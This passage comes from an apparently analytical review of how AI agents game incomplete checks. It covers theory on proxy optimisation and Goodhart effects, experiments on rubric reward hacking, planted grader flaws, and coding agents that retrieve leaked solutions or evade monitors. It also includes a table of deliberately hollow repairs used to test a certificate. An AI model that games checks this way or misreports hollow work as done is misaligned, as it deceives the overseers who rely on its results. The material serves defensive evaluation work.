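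The fixed budget also makes the parts compete. Suppose instead that effort is unlimited but each unit lowers the agent's payoff by 0.25. The agent then puts 4 units into every checked part and 0.16 into every unchecked one, however many checks there are. Total quality rises from 1.2 with no checks to 2.8, 4.4 and 6.0 with one, two and three, and adding a check never makes another part worse. An agent close to its token limit or deadline is more like the fixed-budget version, and one with plenty of tokens and time is more like the unlimited version.

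The square root also matters, because it gives the agent a reason to spread its effort. If quality rose in direct proportion to effort, a single check would lead the agent to put all 12 units into the checked part. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) proves a similar contrast for agents who respond to a classifier. An agent invests in only one feature when the costs of effort on different features add up, but it invests in every feature that helps when costs rise more steeply with effort.

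Two changes improve the example without checking more parts. The first is to make the agent care more about unchecked work. If the weight it gives unchecked parts rises from 0.2 to 0.5, a single check produces a total of 5.66 and a worst part of 1.41, both better than the original agent achieves with two checks. The second is to choose the checked part at random after the work is done. An agent that knows each part has a one-in-three chance of being checked weights them equally, and the total returns to 6.00. Unlike a secret check, this still works when the agent knows the rule.

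Wang and Huang also propose a "distortion index", $\tilde w_i / w_i$, to predict which parts an agent will neglect. It correctly ranks the unchecked parts lowest. However, they claim that a checked part gets too little effort whenever its reward is below its real value, and the example contradicts this. If one part is checked and its reward falls from 1 to 0.9, its index is 0.92, yet it still gets 10.96 of the 12 units, compared with 4 in the best division. The agent's choice depends only on the relative sizes of the weights, so comparing one index with 1 is little help in predicting whether that part will get too little effort.

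### Coverage as tools multiply

Wang and Huang's second proposition is more pessimistic. They argue that as an agent gets more tools, the share of quality that an evaluation can cover tends to zero. With $T$ tools, they assume at least

$$N(T) \ge T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

parts of quality, one for each tool and one for each pair that interacts, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of pairs that do. If every check costs at least a fixed amount and the evaluation budget grows more slowly than $T^2$, the share must shrink towards zero.

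The arithmetic is right. Suppose every pair of tools interacts and the company can run five checks per tool. With 10 tools, there are 55 parts to check (10 tools and 45 pairs), so 50 checks cover 91% of them. With 100 tools, there are 5,050 parts, and 500 checks cover 10%.

The conclusion depends heavily on $\alpha$ staying constant. Wang and Huang defend this by arguing that $\alpha = 0$ would make the tools independent, so combining them would bring no benefit. But the fraction of interacting pairs can shrink towards zero while every tool still interacts with others. If each of 100 tools interacts with five others, there are 250 interacting pairs and 350 parts in all, and 500 checks would be enough. The migration is simpler still, with only seven links among the 28 pairs its eight actions could form.

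The assumption of a fixed cost per part is also doubtful, because one check on the end state can cover many interactions. If the payment system and the bank confirm the details of all 1,000 suppliers, the manager doesn't need to know whether the export tool and the cleaning tool worked well together. The cost then depends on how many outcomes need checking rather than how many ways the tools could spoil them.

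Wang and Huang anticipate this objection and reply that an evaluator with a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, so the agent can improve the score while neglecting everything else. This is a fair criticism of an average, in which a high score on one part can hide a low score on another, but it doesn't apply to a check that passes only if every part is good enough. In the three-part example, suppose a single pass/fail check requires a quality of at least 2 on every part. Each part then needs at least 4 units of effort, so an agent with 12 units can pass only by dividing them equally, which is also the best division.

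That single answer still gives little guidance, because a "no" doesn't show which part failed. An end-state check also misses side effects that don't appear in the end state. The migration could finish with 1,000 perfect records after the agent had left the exported bank details on a shared drive. Such side effects need their own conditions, and more tools probably do create more side effects.

Gaming need not become more severe even if coverage does tend to zero. Wang and Huang say that it does, citing their first proposition, but that proposition shows only that some distortion exists, not that it grows as coverage falls. In the example, an agent doing a three-part task with one check delivers 78% of the best possible total. With 100 equally valuable parts and still only one check, the figure is 93%, and with 1,000 parts it is 99%. The figure rises because the single check affects the agent's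 work less and less, so the agent works almost as it would if nobody were evaluating it.

This is no reason to stop checking, since it again relies on an agent that works well unobserved. But it means the model doesn't support the claim that gaming grows without limit. Wang and Huang propose testing this directly by giving the same AI model more tools and measuring the quality of work that the evaluation doesn't cover.

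### Optimizing an incomplete goal

Under stronger assumptions, leaving out even one part of the goal can be disastrous. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by $L$ attributes that a person cares about. The person's utility $U$ rises with each attribute, but resources are limited, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible. A robot optimizes a proxy that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes.

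Their theorem has two conditions. The first is that for every level $u$, the set

$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u \,\}$$

is compact. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that some attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. Optimizing the proxy will then eventually push utility down to $u$ or below, however low $u$ is. This holds for any continuous proxy that rises with the attributes it includes, and for any method of optimization. The first condition is met, for instance, if each attribute becomes less and less worth its resources as it increases, the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, and none ever becomes nearly free.

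One of the paper's examples is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the system optimizes only revenue and engagement, overall utility rises at first and then falls steeply. The same eventually happens when it optimizes any other pair.

The theorem guarantees failure for a proxy that omits just one attribute, as it does for a proxy that includes only one, which is discouraging for someone adding conditions. But the theorem describes a robot that keeps optimizing indefinitely. A pass-or-fail certificate doesn't reward the agent for doing more than passing, so the pressure to keep optimizing is weaker. That pressure returns if the manager ranks the passing plans by speed or cost.

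The second condition also makes safety constraints useful here, because they can limit how bad a neglected attribute gets. If the worst outcome for a bank-details field is a blank, the company pays late, but much worse outcomes are possible if the agent can also send money.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to hold every attribute outside the proxy at its starting value, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. They admit this is hard when nobody has listed those attributes. It also protects only what already exists, so it would not require the agent to fix the 600 faulty records, which start without correct bank details.

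The second remedy is for a person to update the proxy regularly so that it covers the attributes that currently bring the most utility for the resources they use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small improvements in this proxy raise true utility if the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than the person can respond. Without the assumption about waste, the best guaranteed result comes from switching the robot off immediately. In theory, combining both remedies leads to the best possible state. In the migration, the manager could approve 50 records at a time and revise the conditions between batches.

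### How the measurement goes wrong

Optimizing an imperfect measure doesn't inevitably lead to failure. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) trained agents on imperfect rewards in many small simulated environments, such as grids and random decision problems. In 19.3% of the experiments, increasing the optimization first raised and then lowered the true reward. This rate depends on the environments and rewards they sampled, so it isn't an estimate for real tasks. They also derived a rule for stopping the optimization early that provably avoids the fall.

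*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that the outcome of optimizing a measure depends on how the measurement error is distributed and linked to the goal. The paper defines the measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is the error, and represents optimization as selecting only cases where $M$ exceeds a rising threshold $m$.

If $G$ and $\xi$ both follow bell curves, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, and the goal varies more than the error, then for large $m$

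$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\; m.$$

With $a = 4$, $b = 1$ and zero covariance, the goal rises by about 0.8 for each unit of the measure. A covariance of 1 lowers this to about 0.71, and a covariance of −1 raises it to 1. The goal keeps improving in all three cases, although the measure becomes a poor guide to differences among the top scorers. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

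In another case, constructed by Majka and El-Mhamdi, extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, and large errors occur mostly when the goal is small. The expected goal then falls towards zero as the threshold rises. For one setting of their formula, doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter. The example doesn't prove that this happens for every such link between error and goal, but it resembles gaming. A hollow repair scores well because it skips the work, so its error is largest when its value is smallest.

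A new condition might therefore help most by removing the plans with the largest errors, even if it adds little accuracy for ordinary ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave open how to combine several measures so that the result resists Goodhart's law.

### What the pass rate can't reveal

When agents learn from the checker's verdicts, a new condition also changes what they learn. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies training in which a model gets a reward of 1 if an automatic checker accepts its answer and 0 otherwise. Mistakes that the checker misses therefore earn the same reward as correct answers. If the checker accepts 50% of answers and a fifth of those are mistakes, 40% of all answers are correct. If training raises acceptance to 70% but half of the accepted answers are now mistakes, the average reward rises even though the share of correct answers falls to 35%.

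Let $q$ be the share of mistakes among accepted answers. For correct answers, accepted mistakes and rejected answers, let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which the model's parameters would have to change to make each group more likely. Moya and colleagues prove that, in an idealized version of training, $q$ grows exactly when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

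The first term is positive if learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones also favors accepted mistakes over correct answers. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, so accepted mistakes can reinforce themselves. Adding a condition that rejects the most common mistakes lowers $q$ and, other things being equal, shrinks the second term. But if some accepted mistakes remain and the first term is positive, their share can grow again.

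Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can tell from the training record whether this is happening, even if the record contains every answer, verdict and model parameter. They assume that the checker accepts all correct answers. The record would then be the same whether every accepted answer was correct or some were mistakes, because the checker would give the same verdicts in both cases. For the same reason, no correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer mistakes without also risking fewer correct answers.

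The same applies to a manager who adds a tenth condition and then sees 95% of repairs pass. The agents may be doing the task, or they may have found a hollow repair that satisfies all ten conditions. To find out, somebody has to check some of the accepted repairs using information that the conditions don't use.

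## What happened when checks were added or strengthened

Several experiments from 2026 changed a check while keeping a second measure that the agents weren't trying to satisfy, which helps distinguish better work from gaming. They mostly concern medical questions, science questions and programming, not plan repair, but they show what models did when one way of passing without earning it became harder.

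### A better grader for the same criteria

An open question has no known solution that a program could compare an answer with, so developers often write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a good answer should meet. Another language model acts as the grader and decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 if not. The reward in training is then

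$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

A certificate works in much the same way when a model judges its conditions one by one, except that it usually requires all of them to pass.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more accurate grader prevents gaming. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. They trained on each set twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers by the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

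Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had newly begun to accept and measured what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Grader in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The stronger grader therefore prevented much of the gaming. Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, support this. With the weaker grader, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the stronger grader, it was 0.316 at step 450.

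The mix of grading errors behind the model's false credits also barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36.0% of them, the grader had given credit when the answer met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 34.6%, it had treated something the answer only implied as stated, and in 29.4%, it had accepted a related but different claim. The weaker grader made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions.

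### Criteria that reward mentioning things

Accurate grading didn't make up for what the rubrics left out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the stronger grader against the original model. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them.

| Quality, judged without rubrics | Original model | Trained model |
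|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This probably happened because most criteria rewarded the answer for containing something, such as a list of at least three symptoms or advice to see a doctor. These criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that required the answer to be correct or to leave something out carried only 8.6%. It is much harder to list every way an answer could mislead than to list what a good answer should mention.

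During training, the share of "mention" criteria that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, the first change added about 13 points to the reward and the second subtracted less than 0.2, so the model could add text with little risk to its reward. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims.

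Even without rubrics, the judges had a prompt that told them to rate conciseness, count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate answer. A different prompt might have produced a smaller disagreement, although the fall in factual correctness would be a fault under almost any prompt. The link between the criteria and the decline is also only a correlation. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setup once. They suggest adding criteria that penalize errors but did not test whether this would help.

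The stronger grader reduced the total harm rather than just shifting the gaming from the grader's mistakes to the rubric's gaps. On medical questions, the overall rating fell by 0.95 points for models trained with the stronger grader, compared with 2.26 for those trained with the weaker one. On science questions, it fell by 0.31 points, compared with 1.65. The criteria missing from the rubric account for part of the remaining harm.

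The migration also has "mention" conditions. An agent can satisfy "every bank field is filled" by adding placeholders, or "the report describes every mismatch" by adding text. Before approving a certificate, the manager could mark each condition that an agent could meet just by adding something. If nearly all the conditions are marked, the certificate probably has the same weakness as these rubrics.

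Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a way to tell when training should stop without asking the panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns what the rubrics ask for. In the runs with the weaker grader, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the training reward kept rising. The measure is useful, but it can't reveal a criterion missing from the rubric, because it tracks progress towards the rubric. With the stronger grader, the difference kept shrinking to the end of a run that left the answers worse overall.

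### Flaws planted on purpose

In ordinary training, researchers can't be sure which flaw in a grader a model is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted the flaws themselves. They added 0.5 to the normal grade whenever an answer had a chosen feature: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for itself or a fixed format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two sets of tasks, with one flaw per run.

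The model exploited the flaw in six of the eight runs. On the instruction-following tasks, it began to exploit the bonus for particular words at about step 116 and the bonus for self-praise at about step 478. Early in training, the favored words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, while self-praise was less common in good answers. Ordinary learning would therefore have encouraged the words and discouraged self-praise, which may explain the delay.

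The flaw did harm even though it was discovered late. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a planted flaw. After training with the flaw, a bonus for self-praise, it scored 36.1, which was lower than before training.

In the other two runs, the model never exploited the flaw. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model needed more time, because the rewarded behavior was rare in those tasks. A flawed check can therefore look sound for hundreds of training steps if the model hasn't found the flaw yet.

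### Scoring a random part of the criteria

Another way to make a shortcut less profitable is to reward it only some of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, removed a random part of each rubric at every training step and calculated the reward from the rest:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k\, w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k m_k\, w_k},$$

where $m_k$ is 1 if the rubric keeps criterion $k$ at that step and 0 if not. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the grader scored all 16 on the same criteria so that their rewards were comparable. At the next step, the selection changed.

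GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in training. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, regularly graded answers to questions outside the training data, always with the full rubric. The table shows the average scores Sonnet gave late in training, over steps 400 to 600.

| Model size and subject | All criteria | About 30% removed | About 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
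| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout, which used about half the criteria in training, slowed the gaming but didn't end it. On science questions, the largest model's score fell 21.5 points from a peak of 67.5 with all the criteria, and 16.4 points from a peak of 69.8 with dropout. Someone with access to the stronger grader could therefore get a higher score by stopping training at the peak than by continuing with dropout, where scores averaged 57.4 late in training.

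The medical gains are doubtful. Nearly all the figures come from single runs, but Yang and colleagues repeated one setting, the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria removed. The first run averaged 26.2, which gives the 3-point gain in the table, while the second averaged 23.1, slightly below the run without dropout. If chance alone can produce a 3-point difference, it could explain every medical gain in the table. The gains of 6 to 7 points on science questions are more convincing.

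Dropping more criteria didn't always help. In a separate series of medical runs, removing about 60% of them gave a slightly lower score than removing none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered what made an answer good. Giving extra weight to the criteria on which the 16 answers differed most also did worse than the plain rubric, averaging 27.0 compared with 28.2. Yang and colleagues suggest that this concentrated the training pressure on the criteria the model was learning to game.

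Rubrics often contain redundant criteria, which weakens random removal. If three criteria check the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only one time in eight. So Yang and colleagues also grouped criteria with similar wording and removed whole groups. They report that this raised the stronger grader's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the 2.8 comes from comparing the second runs of the repeated medical setting. In the first runs, removing groups scored 1.1 points lower than removing criteria one by one.

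Dropout only hides criteria that are already written, so it can't supply a missing one. A certificate for a single repair should still test every condition that is practical to check. Random selection is more relevant to a company that trains its agents on the checker's verdicts.

### Case histories from coding agents

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the developers of the Qwen models repaired their own checks over several rounds. It argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, so the checks have to keep changing too.

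In the first case, a model learned to fix real software faults, and tests were used to check each fix. The developers had already removed later versions of the code from the environment and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. After this, tampering with the tests no longer seemed to help. Runs with tampering passed 47.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all runs. But in 4.3% of runs the agent retrieved an existing solution, and those runs passed 72.3% of the time. The tasks in these groups may have differed in difficulty, so the figures don't prove that retrieval caused the higher pass rate. They do suggest that agents could still gain an advantage by looking for other leaks after the known ones were closed.

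The team then added a monitor that read the record of each run and reduced the reward for suspicious ways of getting information. During training, a reviewing agent examined samples of recent runs, and any new kind of shortcut that kept appearing went onto the monitor's list. The results below are averages over three benchmarks, and the last row is the sum of the first two.

| Share of all runs | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
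|---|---|---|
| Passed without triggering the monitor | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed but triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

With the monitor, the total pass rate fell by almost 8 percentage points, but the rate of apparently honest passes rose by 20 points. The total pass rate alone would have made the monitor look harmful.

The same monitor penalized the shortcuts in training and counted them afterwards, so the fall to 0.56% is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that had learned shortcuts the monitor didn't recognize would produce the same figures. Cheng and colleagues' model, for example, learned to evade their repetition detector. The regular search for new shortcuts makes this less likely here, but a count by reviewers who didn't rely on the monitor's list would be much better evidence.

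In the second case, models built web pages, and a judge scored them from the source code and screenshots. The models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. The team replaced this judge with one that used the page. A program clicked, scrolled and filled in forms in a real browser, and a model then scored the code and recordings of what happened. Extra code that changes nothing on the page has little effect on this judge. With the new judge, the models' output stayed at a stable length, and their test scores were higher. In a separate experiment, the team used the new judge to pick the best of four pages for further training, and the model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

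In the third case, the team had an agent evaluate whole software projects and compared its judgments with the results of existing tests. At first, the evaluator often read the code without running it, and it sometimes repaired faults before grading or made excuses for them. The team revised the evaluator's instructions after discovering each problem and measured how often it picked the best of up to four attempts at a project.

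| Version of the instructions | Main change | Picked the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the code | 57.9% |
| 2 | Test the whole project together | 63.9% |
| 3 | Don't repair or defend the work | 62.4% |
| 4 | Read only the code needed | 67.4% |
| 5 | Long lists of forbidden commands and extra procedures | 59.6% |

The fifth version was also worse than the fourth on most of the other measures. The team concluded that the evaluator couldn't follow so many detailed rules coherently. Nobody was trying to game this evaluator, so gaming doesn't explain the decline. Unlike a program, a language model can get worse at checking its existing rules when it is given another one.

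### Checks that people attacked first

Benchmark designers can also look for exploits before anyone relies on the checks. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that an agent could game the checks of more than 15% of the tasks in five major benchmarks for command-line agents.

SWE-Marathon has 20 programming tasks that would take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours each, such as rebuilding a large piece of software in another language. For most tasks, the agent can run some visible tests while it works, but stricter hidden checks decide the result. Before accepting a task, the designers confirmed that a human-written solution passed and that an agent that did nothing failed. They also had an agent search for ways to pass without doing the work, and they revised any task where it found one.

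Depending on the task, the hidden checks compare the new program's behavior with that of an existing one, measure its speed or inspect it for signs of a shortcut. For four of the tasks, another agent also tries out the finished product's interface, and the score is the lower of the two results.

Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of models and agent software five times on each task, for a total of 1,300 runs. No combination solved more than 30% of the tasks. A language model reviewed the record of every run and found attempted exploits in 13.8% of them, including runs in which the agent only probed the checks or drafted a shortcut it didn't submit. Reportedly, none of the exploits earned any reward, and the attempts used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work.

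If those figures are right, the exploits took far less effort than the work, so the checks didn't make gaming hard enough to deter it and could prevent it only by rejecting every exploit.

The 13.8% comes to about 179 runs. If the runs were independent, zero successful exploits in 179 attempts would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.7% per attempt, at 95% confidence. The uncertainty is greater than that because the runs cover only 20 tasks. An exploit that got past both the checks and the model that examined the records would also count as an honest success.

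Two other projects strengthened their checks after agents got past them. Multi-step SWE turned each successful attack into a new check, and Gaia2 added a check that ended one exploit. These are good results against known attacks, but they give less assurance about new ones, such as the new kind of damage that sometimes got past Bhardwaj and colleagues' checks.

### Whether stronger models game more

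SpecBench evaluates agents on 30 long programming tasks, using visible tests that each cover a single feature and hidden tests that combine features. The agents scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests but lower on the hidden ones. The gap was smaller for stronger models. It grew with program size, as Desai and colleagues also note.

The gap could come from gaming, if agents write code to pass the visible tests and neglect the rest. But an honest agent of limited ability would produce the same pattern. Suppose every feature works on its own, and any two features work together with probability $q$, independently of the other pairs. A hidden test that combines $k$ features involves $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so it passes with probability

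$$q^{\,k(k-1)/2}.$$

| Chance that two features work together | Tests that combine 3 features | Tests that combine 5 features |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% pass | 60% pass |
| 99% | 97% pass | 90% pass |

In this example, the visible score is always 100%. If larger programs have tests that combine more features, the gap grows with program size and shrinks as the agent gets better, even without any gaming. These are SpecBench's two main trends, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from gaming.

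Other evidence could show whether an agent took a shortcut or was unable to do the work. Code that recognizes the visible tests and returns stored answers is hard to explain as an honest mistake. Researchers could also give the agent some of the combined tests and see how quickly it fixes the faults. An agent that had neglected the connections between features should improve a lot, while one that couldn't build them should still struggle. As with hollow repairs, this distinction affects the choice of remedy but not whether to approve the work.

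In June 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the result depended heavily on how cheating was counted. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was 11.3 hours if runs with cheating counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considers neither figure robust. Cheating didn't necessarily increase the number of successes by the same factor, because a few more successes on the longest tasks can raise the estimate a great deal.

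SpecBench's and METR's estimates don't contradict each other. As models improve, they make fewer honest mistakes, which narrows a gap like SpecBench's even if they cheat as often as before. METR counted cheating separately, so a drop in honest mistakes wouldn't lower its estimates.

The training experiments also give mixed evidence on whether more capable models game checks less. In Yang and colleagues' runs without dropout, the training grader overrated the smallest model's medical answers by an average of 50.0 points and the largest model's by 40.3. But when Mahmoud and colleagues trained models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with the weaker grader, the share of newly accepted criteria that the panel rejected rose by about 25 percentage points for all three. The larger models gave better answers but exploited the grader about as much. Lack of skill can even limit gaming. In Wang and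 colleagues' study, exploitation of the planted bonus for a fixed format spread unusually slowly, presumably in part because the model struggled with the format. It produced that format only 66% of the time when directly asked.

### Why some checks held

The checks that kept working tended to examine the result of the work, while those that failed judged a description of it or counted its parts. The Qwen Team's browser judge and SWE-Marathon's hidden tests both ran what the agent had built. The rubrics gave credit for mentioning the right things, so longer text could score higher by mentioning more of them.

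The way a check combines its results also matters. A rubric adds up the scores for its criteria, so in Mahmoud and colleagues' study many small gains in coverage outweighed the loss of accuracy. Taking the lowest result, as SWE-Marathon does for some tasks, stops gains on one measure from offsetting losses on another, but it doesn't help with a quality that no check covers.

Several of the more successful checks also changed in response to attacks, either before use or during training. The manager has to keep updating the checks, because a list of past exploits goes out of date as agents find new ones.

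These experiments don't show which of these features made the difference, because the agents were also under different amounts of pressure. The rubric-trained models had hundreds of training steps to learn what their grader would accept, while SWE-Marathon's agents were only being tested and did not learn from the verdicts. If a company trains its agents on repairs that a certificate approved, its situation is closer to that of the rubric-trained models, and a good record from before that training is weak evidence of how well the certificate will work afterwards.

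## Testing a certificate and deciding which repairs it may approve

Before letting a certificate approve repairs, the manager needs to know how often it accepts hollow repairs and how often it rejects honest ones. The manager can't determine either rate from the conditions alone, so the manager has to write repairs of both kinds and submit them.

*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) tested Dafny specifications by checking that each one accepted the right outputs and then counting how many altered outputs it rejected. One specification was for a program that finds the numbers two lists share. For the lists 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, the answer is 4 and 5. Human reviewers had labeled the specification strong, but it also accepted 4 alone, because it required only that every number in the result be in both lists. Some of the test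 cases were wrong, such as one that gave 25 as the cube of 5, so someone should confirm that each repair used to test a certificate is correctly labeled hollow or honest.

*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests starting states as well. A faithful specification must accept valid inputs and reject invalid ones, then accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones. For the migration, the valid starting states must include one with 600 faulty records, because a certificate that covers only clean data cannot be used to verify the repair.

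### Hollow repairs written by hand

Each hollow repair should be a complete plan with its own certificate, and the manager should run it on copies of both purchasing systems. Writing at least one hollow repair to get past each part of the certificate will show which parts are weak.

| Hollow repair | What should reject it |
|---|---|
| Fill every faulty bank field with zeros | The target condition |
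| Correct 550 records properly and fill the last 50 with zeros | A target condition that covers every record |
| Classify 200 difficult suppliers as inactive | The fixed list of suppliers |
| Give two suppliers each other's account numbers | The bank's match of names and numbers |
| Write a script that fills in zeros but declares "confirmed details" | The rule that new tools earn no credit without evidence |
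| Restart the count from 600 after every failure | The rule that the count continues from its last value |

Suppose the manager writes 40 of these, uses 20 to find and fix weaknesses in the certificate, and saves the other 20 to test the fixed version. The second set is necessary because anyone can keep fixing a certificate until it rejects every repair in a known set. Bhardwaj and colleagues did this with their checks, which then missed a new kind of damage.

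If the certificate accepts 2 of the 20 saved repairs, the best estimate of its error rate is 10%, but the true rate could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence. If it accepts 6 of 60, the estimate is still 10%, but the upper limit falls to 19%. Both limits hold only if agents submit hollow repairs much like the manager's, which is doubtful.

### Checks that no honest repair can pass

The honest repairs should differ as much as real ones might. One could replace cleaning with three new actions, another could call an existing cleaning routine, and a third could work in batches of 50 on a different server. If the certificate rejects one, the manager should find out whether a condition is wrong or the proof took too long to check.

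A certificate may also reject every honest repair. Suppose it requires eight-digit account numbers, but 30 suppliers have foreign accounts with longer ones. An agent can then pass only by making a hollow repair, either shortening those numbers or dropping the suppliers.

Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, try to prove that a programming task has this kind of fault before an agent starts work. One language-model agent reads the task description and the code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behavior as an executable specification in Lean, a language with a built-in proof checker. A second agent translates the tests into Lean. A third writes a connector that feeds each test's inputs to the specification and compares the results. Lean then checks a proof that at least one test fails. If $Spec$ is the formal version of the description and $Test$ is the formal version of the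 tests, this establishes that no program $f$ satisfies both:

$$\neg\exists f.\ Spec(f) \wedge Test(f).$$

One task's description required four-digit years, so year 1 should appear as "0001". A corrupted test had "001" as its expected output. The specification produced "0001", and Lean confirmed the conflict.

Biyani and Dvijotham altered a test in each of 349 real software tasks so that it contradicted the task's description. They also asked a language model to judge the same tasks and took the majority of five verdicts. The table gives the results with GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles.

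| Outcome | SpecGuard | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Found the conflict | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Declared the altered task consistent | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarm on an unaltered task | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard did better here because it returned "inconclusive" where the judge wrongly cleared the task. It also produced a formal proof for 51.1% of the altered tasks. Claude Fable 5 gave the highest detection rate of any model, 72.8%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, treating every inconclusive result as a warning would catch about 92% of the conflicts but also delay about 24% of the sound tasks.

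The proofs apply to the formal versions of the description and tests, which may not match the originals. When an expert audited 60 of the proved conflicts, 52 had faithful translations, 2 had weak ones and 6 had spurious ones. One proof gave the right verdict without using the value the test required, so it would have held for any test. On 22 genuine conflicts from public software projects, SpecGuard found 9 (8 with proofs), missed 1 and was inconclusive on 12.

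Biyani and Dvijotham assume that the task description is trustworthy, and they cover only behavior that can be written as inputs and outputs. A more important limit for certificates is that SpecGuard looks only for checks that contradict the task, so it can miss checks that are too weak. For example, "every record is marked migrated" does not contradict the task, because a real migration satisfies it, but the placeholders satisfy it too.

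### Changing the program or the condition

Mutation testing can help find conditions that are too weak. Programmers originally used it to evaluate tests, by making small faulty changes to a program and checking whether any test failed. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) applies it to specifications instead. The tool makes a small change to a Dafny program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and verifies the program again. If the changed program still passes, the specification may be too weak.

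Across 794 programs, specifications caught an average of 82% of the changes. The rest needed a human reader, because some changes don't affect what a program does. Amaral and colleagues spent eight hours reading 284 uncaught changes from 24 files. They traced 77 to five weak specifications, while 157 were harmless and 50 were unclear. Finding the five weak specifications was worth a day's work, even though more than half of the changes they read were harmless.

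*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) changes the specification instead. It makes the specification slightly stronger and checks whether the existing program still satisfies it. If so, the program does something the original specification didn't require, and a person has to decide whether it should have been required. This check flagged 61 changes, 13 of which Goldweber and colleagues considered false alarms. For a verified file server, the flagged changes showed that a version that always returned an error could satisfy the original specification.

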